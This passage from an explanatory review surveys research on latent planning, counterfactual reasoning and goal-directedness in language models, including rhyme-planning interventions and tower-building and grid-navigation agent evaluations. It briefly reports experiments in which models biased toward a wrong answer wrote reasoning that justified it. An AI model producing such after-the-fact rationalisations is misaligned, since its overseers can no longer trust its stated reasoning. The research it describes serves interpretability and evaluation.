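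Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues cite, argue that a system can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own if it spends the same time on every token. This is a good reason not to expect a model to solve a long problem in a single token. But a model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass through the network with each token, much as the Sokoban networks got extra time by waiting.

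Written reasoning has a different weakness, in that it may not have determined the answer. Maar and colleagues describe experiments in which other researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote an explanation that justified it. The models had apparently settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. To show that a written plan guides an agent, researchers therefore have to change the plan and check whether the action changes too.

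### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, writes rhyming poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

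To see what happened inside the network, they built a more readable approximation of it from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original network:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit.
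- When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.
- When they swapped the planned words for "green" in the carrot poem, it had an effect only at the line break, and not at any other position they tried.

They also traced how the planned word affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like".

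These experiments show that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model was improvising in the rest or their approximation had missed the features. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes.

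This planning is also limited. The network represents two possible endings and leads up to one of them, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that it predicts how each line would turn out and picks the better one, as a planner at the junction does when it compares going left with going right.

### A causal definition of latent planning

Being able to predict a model's later words from its activity is not enough to show that it plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. They therefore set two conditions for latent planning:

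1. Forward planning: an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it, and not merely as the very next token.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would satisfy the first condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the second condition probably fails.

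To test both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen used sentences in which a short word depends on a later one. One was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of the more common "a", a model has to take the next noun into account. They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

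| Model size | Choosing "an" when it is correct | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; they always write "a" | Rarely active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Far fewer are active when the model fails |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Many are active, even when the model fails |

In another task, the smaller models had to choose "is" or "are" to match the number of dogs remaining. They could calculate the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so an inability to work out the later word doesn't explain their failures.

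Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the coming noun. Setting them to zero made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many failures. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models tend to write anyway. The benefit of boosting the features came largely through intermediate steps, such as features for writing "an", rather than from the feature for "accountant" directly raising the probability of "an". When they boosted the noun features while holding the rest of the network's features fixed, the benefit largely disappeared.

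This is planning one word ahead. In a test of longer-range planning, the models received the opening lines of 985 couplets. The largest model completed about 60% with a full rhyme. Inserting features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switch to that rhyme with up to about 40% accuracy, so these models planned forwards.

Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence of backward planning. They took second lines that the models had written with and without the inserted rhyme, removed the last word of each, and had the models complete them while still inserting the new rhyme. If the models had planned backward from that rhyme, they should have been more likely to end on it when completing the lines written with it inserted, but there was almost no difference. In a few cases the largest model seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the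 night", but it rarely planned further.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", the text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. They didn't test this, but a useful test would be to compare the same model before and after such training.

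### How widespread is latent planning?

Maar and colleagues conclude more broadly that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open-weight models. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between a model's activity on lines ending in one rhyme and on lines ending in the other. Adding this difference at a single position could change the rhyme of the next line. For example, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the difference added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

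The new rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. The method worked in every model when applied at the last word of the first line, so it may have changed which word the model was rhyming with. A model that picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of its own line would then also write "light".

The words before the rhyme are more informative. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rhyme had influenced the earlier words at least slightly. In a separate test with questions, pushing a model towards a particular answer also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

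Maar and colleagues' results conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than the word "universal" suggests. Their test can detect a slight influence of the rhyme on the rest of the line because it removes the other clues to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test measures whether that influence still helps a model that already has the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also find that planning is weaker in smaller models.

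Maar and colleagues also changed the activity at the line break, where Claude's planned words were active, but this had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the next word. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the first line instead.

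This is a clear case of a network containing information that it doesn't use. In Gemma-3-27B, changing only the information that five attention heads carried to the line break reproduced about 90% of the full effect. However, Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems for these interventions, and the results varied considerably between pairs.

A model can also switch between planning and improvising. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Its features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before it wrote the word, and no feature met their criteria for planning. So the small model produced a rhyme without the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

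The same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After naming the list, it wrote a comma instead of closing the bracket, because it was about to specify the element to sort by. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for this later step, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test. The model improvised on other tasks, and even on neighbouring tokens within a task.

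In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that how far ahead a model plans also depends on how much it has already written. They had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters write 60 random guesses of people's heights, and tried to predict later guesses from the models' activity. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the model wrote more, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for one model and almost all of it for the other.

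Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan that becomes more stable. It could also mean that the sequences became more regular, as with the model that counts in twos. Yan and colleagues didn't change the activity to see whether later guesses would change, so their result is much weaker evidence of planning than the interventions on rhymes.

### Testing counterfactual reasoning

The two versions of the junction could serve as a strict test of counterfactual reasoning. We tell a model that the robot turned left and got nothing, then ask what it would have collected on average by turning right on that visit. The answer is 10 with a shared power supply and 6 with a separate coin. Simply forecasting the result of a right turn gives 6 both times, and always treating the shut door as evidence about the right-hand prize gives 10 both times, so a model has to get both questions right to show that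 it uses the observation only when it is relevant.

Even then, we would know only that the model can do the calculation when asked. It might not do it when choosing its own actions. Success on practical tasks is also weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning, because an agent can often just try again instead. Suppose a programming agent makes a change and a test fails. It can restore the old code and try a different change. If the program is deterministic, the new result is what would have happened had the agent made that change first.

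In the poetry experiments, the researchers, rather than the models, find the counterfactual answers. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude choose the most probable token at every step, which made its output deterministic. They could therefore suppress "rabbit", run the model again, and learn how the same line would have ended. Maar and colleagues had their models sample tokens at random and compared how often each rhyme appeared in 1,000 couplets, which gives the average effect of an intervention. To find out how a particular couplet would have ended, they would have needed to keep the random draws the same, as the Gumbel-max model does.

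None of these experiments tests the language model itself on a strict counterfactual question, so they provide no evidence about whether it could answer one.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in the prompt, so researchers can measure how well it pursues that goal without first having to infer it. But poor results may simply mean that the task was too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability with the score

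(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. If there are four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make 17 cm. Suppose a model could reach 16.8 cm by measuring as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task, but actually reaches 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

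Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by testing it on each part of the task separately, then simulating thousands of towers using the errors it made in those tests. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of equal height, building the towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but most models fell short on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them.

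A model's goal-directedness score did not always match its success at the task. No model built the towers perfectly when there were disturbances, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but it scored lower because it did no better on the full task than models that were worse at building.

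The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what it could have achieved. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, because its developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

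### Looking inside an agent in a grid

Everitt and colleagues compared behaviour with ability, whereas *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with what the agent appears to represent about its surroundings. The agent, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, saw a map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

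In the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the agent was responding to the goal's location rather than to a familiar layout.

Arghal and colleagues also blocked the way with a locked door, so the agent needed a key. It reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still collected the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path went towards the key. The researchers suggest the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So it could pursue a necessary subgoal, but an object that looked like a subgoal could also distract it.

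They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the network's activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and tended to place the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. They also checked the agent's mistakes against the reconstructed map and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one.

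Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. If the agent were acting on the reconstructed map, that map should predict its moves better than the real one does. But on average, 82.5% of its moves were right on the reconstructed map, compared with about 87% on the real one. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

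The network also contained some information about future moves. A decoder could predict the agent's next move 41.5% of the time before the agent wrote its reasoning and 66.5% afterward. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, it was worse at predicting five or more moves. The agent therefore seems to start with a rough plan, and its activity then concentrates on the next few moves.

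It is unclear whether the agent uses this rough plan. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in a single layer at the positions where they had trained their probes, the agent's moves did not change. Its moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the map or just before the agent wrote its move. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could redirect a Sokoban network by editing the plan they had decoded.

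### Which criteria do these systems meet?

The evidence is strongest where engineers built the planning in, and weakest for counterfactual reasoning.

| Criterion | Systems | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a separate program | Language models with a classical planner | The planner searches possible sequences of actions by design | Evidence that the language model itself plans |
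| Solving planning problems alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 | Correct solutions to new problems | Evidence of how the models found them |
| Latent planning | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B in couplets, Qwen-3 14B when choosing "an" | Changing the represented word or rhyme changes what the model writes | Evidence that the models compare alternatives by their outcomes |
| Counterfactual reasoning, strictly | None of those tested here | None | Questions that separate it from forecasting |
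| Pursuing a given goal | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B | Nearly full use of abilities, or efficient routes when the layout changes | Tests of goals that are not in the prompt |

A language-model agent can also respond at once to news that the left-hand prize has dropped to 2, if the news is in its prompt, and so would pass the devaluation test. But human writing contains many examples of people changing their minds after hearing news, so the model may have learned the right response without working out what prize each turn would lead to.

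The evidence for the different criteria also comes mostly from different models. The clearest experiments on latent planning involve rhymes and single words, while the best planning scores come from much larger models, and nobody has examined their internal workings in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro may solve its planning problems by comparing imagined futures, but its score alone can't show this.
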